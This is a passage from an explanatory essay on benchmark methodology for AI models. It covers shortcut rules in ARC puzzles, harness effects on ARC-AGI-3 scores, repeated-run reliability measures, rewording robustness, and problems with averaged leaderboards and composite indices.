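On the ordinary test, the three proprietary models got 84% to 89% of the grids right. All five models were also given five extra tests per puzzle, and they passed all five on 21% to 58% of puzzles, depending on the model. Part of this gap is expected, because a model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five only 59% of the time. More worryingly, models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written a correct program for it, so a correct rule in one answer is weak evidence that the model will follow it in the next.

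When Beger and colleagues ran o3, Gemini and Claude three times on the same tasks, the stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall share of rules in each class barely changed between runs, so the percentages in the table are more reliable than any single example of a model's rule.

### How solid the comparison with people is

The human figure of 7% is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. Those rules were missing or unclear, or didn't answer the question. Excluding them raises the share of unintended or incorrect rules to 9%. If all of them were unintended, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but if even a third of them were unintended, the human share would be nearly twice the published one.

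The earlier study also didn't collect rules from people who got the grid wrong, so nobody knows how often people found the right rule and then made a mistake, and the table can't include those cases.

People also saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models got their best results from digits. Someone who had to solve the middle-colour puzzle from a list of numbers might well notice the order of the numbers too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are criticising an inference that took past high scores in this same text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their reply counts against that inference, but it doesn't show that people would avoid the shortcuts under the same conditions.

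All three models now have much stronger successors, and the 27% shouldn't be applied to those newer models. The newer models in the PotARCin experiment still had large gaps between getting the grid right and passing the other tests, but that experiment didn't sort their rules into intended and unintended ones.

### Is an unintended rule still a grasp of structure?

Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as a mismatch with the rules that people were supposed to find, rather than as wrong. They add that nonhuman reasoning can be desirable, for example when it reveals new patterns in protein sequences.

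A puzzle's demonstrations never determine a single rule, which weakens the argument that a rule fitting all of them has captured something real about the puzzle. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a 3×3 grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. Two researchers separately wrote programs to generate more examples of this puzzle. One kept the grids at 3×3, while the other divided wider grids into three regions and coloured each row by the region containing its grey cell. Both versions fit the demonstrations. Chollet's preference for simple rules about objects, numbers and geometry is an assumption about which rule to choose, like expecting 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8.

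Some unintended rules are also close to the intended concept. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. This is a reasonable definition of "outside", and it doesn't depend on the numerical order of the colour codes. The rule would fail on a solid 3×3 magenta block, whose centre cell touches only magenta, but it captures much more of the puzzle's structure than sorting colour codes does.

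Under the working definition of understanding, some unintended rules show more understanding than others. Claude's rule for the middle colour fails when two colours are swapped, so it depends on the digits rather than the arrangement of the cells. Gemini's rule for "outside" gives right answers in many new grids. To judge whether a model understands a puzzle, a tester should check which changes to the puzzle leave its rule working, since the labels "intended" and "unintended" are only a rough guide to that.

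Models' internal activity also suggests that they can pick up real structure that differs from the designers' concepts. Mondorf and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity was more alike for two puzzles with the same label than for two with different labels, which would be 50% by chance. The figure peaked at 73% when the label was the operation a puzzle required, such as recolouring or moving an object. In the same layer of the network, it was 65% when the label was the puzzle's concept. The researchers haven't tested whether the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

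### Counting actions as well as answers

Models score near the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people with no special training solved each one. As with ARC-AGI-1, scoring the whole grid excludes guessing but doesn't show whether the model found the intended rule.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The testers also compare the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, the median number that people needed to complete each level. A system that tries everything until something works may finish a level, but it uses far more actions than one that has worked out the rules.

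*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published when OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, reports two sets of results on games that ARC Prize keeps private. Each set used a different *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations.

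| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it was not relying on trial and error. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that the model is an artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

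Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested on the Standard harness. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times as high. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled its scores.

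A low score with the Standard harness can therefore mean that a model failed to write down something it had already worked out. People don't have to start each turn with only their notes, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. ARC Prize also believes a future general intelligence should succeed with the Standard harness too.

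GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. One note, for example, was a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3 and then retract another to length 2. Because the model relies on these notes in later turns, they are better evidence of its method than a rule it writes next to a finished answer.

Some developers build rule-checking into their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, an agent that must show that a proposed rule reproduces everything it has seen in a game so far before it takes another action based on that rule. This check rejects rules that contradict what the agent has seen, but Claude's rule for the middle colour would pass because it fits every demonstration.

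## Models with the same benchmark average and different reliability

Asking a model the same question several times can show differences that a single score leaves out, even if the model never explains its answers. Suppose two models average 50% on a benchmark. One always solves the same half of the questions and fails the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any question on any attempt. If a tester asks every question ten times, the first model answers half of the questions correctly all ten times, but the second does so for only about one question in 1,024 ((½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024).

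Two common measures use such repeated runs. If pᵢ is the probability that a model solves question i on one attempt, then

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = the average of pᵢᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

| Attempts | Steady, at least one right | Steady, all right | Erratic, at least one right | Erratic, all right |
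|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

From the second attempt on, both measures give the two models different scores, but they rank them in opposite orders. A programmer whose tests catch every wrong answer should prefer the erratic model and let it try again, while a company that sends out payments without checking them should prefer the steady model and use it only for the tasks it can do.

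The erratic model's record is what blind guessing would produce on a two-option test. On programming tasks with no realistic chance of a lucky guess, the same record would mean that the model can solve every task, but not reliably.

A single run can't distinguish the models. Over many runs of a 100-question benchmark, the steady model would score 50 every time, while the erratic model's score would vary with a standard deviation of 5, so even the total scores would be some evidence of the difference. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many papers report only the success rate on one attempt, and too often estimate it from a single run.

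### Twenty attempts at the same task

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task. Several models solved nearly every task at least once but solved few tasks in all 20 runs.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | All 20 successful (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
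| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by success rate on one attempt, with 58.3%, but second by the chance of 20 successes, with 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 with 47.5%. At least three models therefore did better than GPT-6 Astra on a single attempt and worse over 20.

The figures in the last column are slightly too high. GPT-5.2 solved 44 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs. The published estimate is higher because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved in 19 runs still counts as 0.36 of a task.

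GPT-5.2 also failed 77 tasks in every run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a model with no observed successes on a task may still have a nonzero probability of solving it. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing it 20 times in a row.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures an agent's capability by its average success rate and its reliability by the share of tasks it solves in every run.

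### Rewording the question

People phrase the same request in different ways, so *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of equivalent wordings of each question that a model answers correctly. The paper calls this share the question's *accessibility*, and the list of shares for all questions the model's accessibility profile.

GPT-4.1-mini reworded questions from six benchmarks, for example by reordering clauses or using a more casual tone. The researchers discarded versions that were too close to the original. They kept the rest only if other language models judged the meaning to be the same and another program found that the original and reworded questions implied each other. People checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with this screening on 97% to 98%.

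Every question had at least five valid wordings, with a median of 7 to 10 depending on the benchmark. Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each benchmark. The models ranged from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-Mini, so the results don't cover current flagship models.

The *reliable share* is the percentage of questions that a model gets right in every wording tested. The *latent share* is the percentage it gets right in at least one. The original wording is among those tested, so a model's ordinary accuracy always lies between the two. These are the medians over all models:

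| Benchmark | Reliable share | Ordinary accuracy | Latent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 58.2% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% |

Faghih and colleagues then compared 164 pairs of models whose accuracies on a benchmark were within 3 points of each other. In 40 pairs, about a quarter, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share, and in 16 of these the difference in reliable share was statistically significant. If the models in every pair were equally reliable, chance would produce about four significant differences in that direction. The excess is probably real, although the pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in several.

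Averaging over all the wordings of a question can still hide differences in reliability. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other. But given five different wordings of a question, LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points more likely than LLaMA-3.1 8B to get all five right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right.

Pass@2 and pass^2 gave opposite rankings in 62 of the 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points of each other. This is not very surprising, because the two measures always add up to twice the average (1 − (1 − p)² + p² = 2p). If two models have the same average, the one that is ahead on one measure must be behind on the other. The size of the gaps is more informative, and the models differed by more than 2 points on both measures in only 11 pairs.

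Rewording a question usually changes whether a model answers correctly more often than repeating it does. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time between two attempts at the same wording and 17.2% of the time between two different wordings. Rewording made the larger difference in 11 of 12 comparisons of this kind. A tester who only repeats one wording will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable a model is for people who word their questions differently.

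The reliable share falls as the tester tries more wordings, because even a model with a 90% chance of answering each one correctly will eventually get one wrong. The share also covers only half of the working definition of understanding. A model that has memorised an answer may repeat it correctly in every wording, so a tester still needs paired items.

### Uneven accuracy within a benchmark

A benchmark's average can also combine very different results on different subjects. If most questions in a biology benchmark are about microbiology, a model that is good only at microbiology will get a good biology score. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called *Harmony* to detect such differences.

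They group a benchmark's questions into clusters for which a model makes similar predictions. A cluster with a share wᵢ of the questions and accuracy aᵢ gets a mass proportional to

wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − A)/b)²)

where A is the average accuracy and b depends on how far the clusters' accuracies typically lie from their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points. The masses are scaled to add up to 1. Harmony is their entropy divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of clusters, so it is 1 when all the masses are equal and close to 0 when one cluster has nearly all the mass.

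A few made-up cases show how it works:

| Cluster sizes | Accuracy in each cluster | Average | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 1 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 85%, 10%, 10% | 70% | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 0.58 |
| 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% | 50% | 1 |

Harmony correctly separates the model that always gets 70% from the one that is good only at the largest subject. But when one cluster is much larger than the others, Harmony is low even if the average describes every cluster exactly. The steady model from the start of this section could get a perfect Harmony of 1 if the questions it solves form one cluster and those it fails form another, because both clusters are equally far from the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend Harmony to supplement the results for each subdomain, and these cases are a good reason to publish those results too.

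The researchers calculated Harmony for 36 open-weight models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. Their method removes 5% of the questions from the most even benchmarks and up to half from the least even ones, so the larger shifts may be partly due to removing more questions.

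A tester can also split a benchmark's questions by their correct answer. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models whether strings of letters read the same backwards. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-2B was right on 43.0% of the English palindromes and 96.5% of the other English words. With equal numbers of each, its average is 69.75%.

A model that made random errors on about 30% of all words would get the same average as Qwen3.5-2B, which instead has a strong tendency to answer "no". Its "yes" answers are right 92% of the time, but its "no" answers only 63%. It accepts 43% of the palindromes and only 3.5% of the other words, so it isn't guessing.

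The average also depends on how common palindromes are. If only 1% of the words were palindromes, Qwen3.5-2B would average 96%, but a program that always printed "no" would get 99%.

### Leaderboards and composite indices

Leaderboards often average scores again across several tasks, and Larni and colleagues call such leaderboards "shape-blind". On the SyntaxBench leaderboard, GPT-OSS-20B comes first with an average of 82% over six tasks. It scored 89% at counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, but only 6.75% at extracting the text between two given positions in a long document. Its other four scores average about 99%. The overall average is therefore lower than five of its six scores and far above the sixth.

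People may also care more about some parts of an average than others. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 809 measures of how they treat users. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. An average of the two kinds of measure could mislead a parent who mainly wants to know whether a chatbot will harm a teenager.

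Some leaderboards average ranks instead of scores. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) examined one called TabArena, which compares 27 models on 51 datasets. These models make predictions from tables, such as a house's price from its size and location, and are not language models. The researchers added an imaginary model that came either first or last on each dataset. Even when it came first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on four of the five main metrics. Another imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset ranked first by average rank and by Elo, a chess rating system based on wins against each opponent.

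Among 28 models, one that comes first on half of the datasets and last on the other half has an average rank of 14.5, while one that always comes sixth has an average rank of 6. The first-or-last model wins half of its comparisons with other models, and the consistent model wins 22 out of 27, or 81%. The *harmonic mean rank*, which averages 1/rank and then inverts the result, reverses the order, giving the first-or-last model 1.9 and the consistent model 6.

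The same thing happens to a lesser degree with real models. RealMLP led TabArena when it was published, but in this analysis it was among the best models on only two of the 51 datasets. It ranked well mainly because it rarely did badly. Nine of the 27 models clearly won on at least one dataset. The exact number is uncertain because Tschalzev and colleagues treat two models as tied when a statistical test finds no significant difference, which they acknowledge doesn't prove the models are equally good.

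Composite indices place models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such an index to 1,324 average scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates regularly, uses the same approach. Both indices use the formula from item response theory without the guessing parameter, and apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

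Ho and colleagues warn that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves essentially doubles its weight in the index, even though the questions stay the same, because the index uses only each benchmark's average. A simple average has the same problem. A model that scores 80% in maths and 40% in coding averages 60%. If a tester reports algebra and geometry separately, and the model scores 80% in each, its average rises to 67%.

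Ho and colleagues also accept that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Two models with the same index value can therefore have different strengths.

### Why testers still use averages

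Testers can estimate an average precisely with relatively few questions. Faghih and colleagues calculated how precisely they could measure reliability without asking more questions than in one ordinary run. With three wordings of each of 200 BFCL questions, the average over wordings was almost always within 5 points of its full value for 67% of the models. The chance of getting all three wordings right was that accurate for only 6%. But with two wordings of each of 300 questions, both measures were that accurate for every model. Testers can therefore measure reliability on a benchmark the size of BFCL without asking extra questions, though this is harder on small benchmarks.

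Small samples can also be enough to compare models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that model comparisons based on subsets of a whole benchmark were almost as accurate for new questions from the same source as for the benchmark's original questions.

For models that are far apart, the average usually gives the same ranking as more detailed measures. Across all the models in the rewording study, the rankings by accuracy and by reliable share had a Kendall's τ (a measure of how similar two rankings are) of 0.83 to 0.93. If there are no ties, the two measures put 91% to 97% of model pairs in the same order. Tschalzev and colleagues also consider averages useful for choosing a robust default model. Someone who has to pick one model for many unfamiliar datasets has little use for one that does very well on half of them and very badly on the rest.

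Averages also help track progress. Ho and colleagues compared their index with a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, while the median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks adds information, but newer models tend to do better on both measures, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

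A model's average accuracy can rise while its reliability falls. When Faghih and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, its accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.2 points, but its reliable share fell by 4.4. Reasoning doesn't always reduce reliability, though. On GSM8K, it raised the reliable share more than it raised accuracy for all six Qwen3 models they tested.

### Predicting results on new tasks

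A benchmark score is most useful if it helps predict performance on tasks outside the benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the model-benchmark pairs missing. It then hid some known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation in subsets of the data with no missing scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also finds that many benchmark scores depend on a few shared skills.

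So a model's averages on some benchmarks provide a lot of information about its average on another. But half of the predictions were off by more than 4.6 points, which is larger than the accuracy gap in any of the 164 close pairs. Such predictions are accurate enough to identify a much stronger model, but often not to determine which of two closely matched models is stronger.

More specific predictions are less dependable. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted how well models would solve maths problems in a language left out of the calculation. The average error was 3.2 points for the language's overall difficulty and 6.0 points for a particular model in that language. Features of the languages accounted for 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did on particular languages. The most striking error was for Apertus-70B in English,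 which scored 23% against a prediction of 75%.

The same problem occurs within a dataset. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had language models predict different columns of the same tables. Their performance varied so much between columns that the average for a dataset was a weak guide to performance on any one column.

Information about a task helps predict whether a model will succeed on it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted coding agents' success from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. Its predictions on new tasks from four benchmarks beat a baseline that always used the agent's average success rate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates what each question requires of a model and uses those ratings to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

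Such predictions could also separate the steady model from the erratic one. If the questions the steady model solves have something recognisable in common, a good predictor could learn to identify them and be right nearly every time. For the erratic model, no predictor could do better than 50% on average, because the outcome of each attempt doesn't depend on the question.
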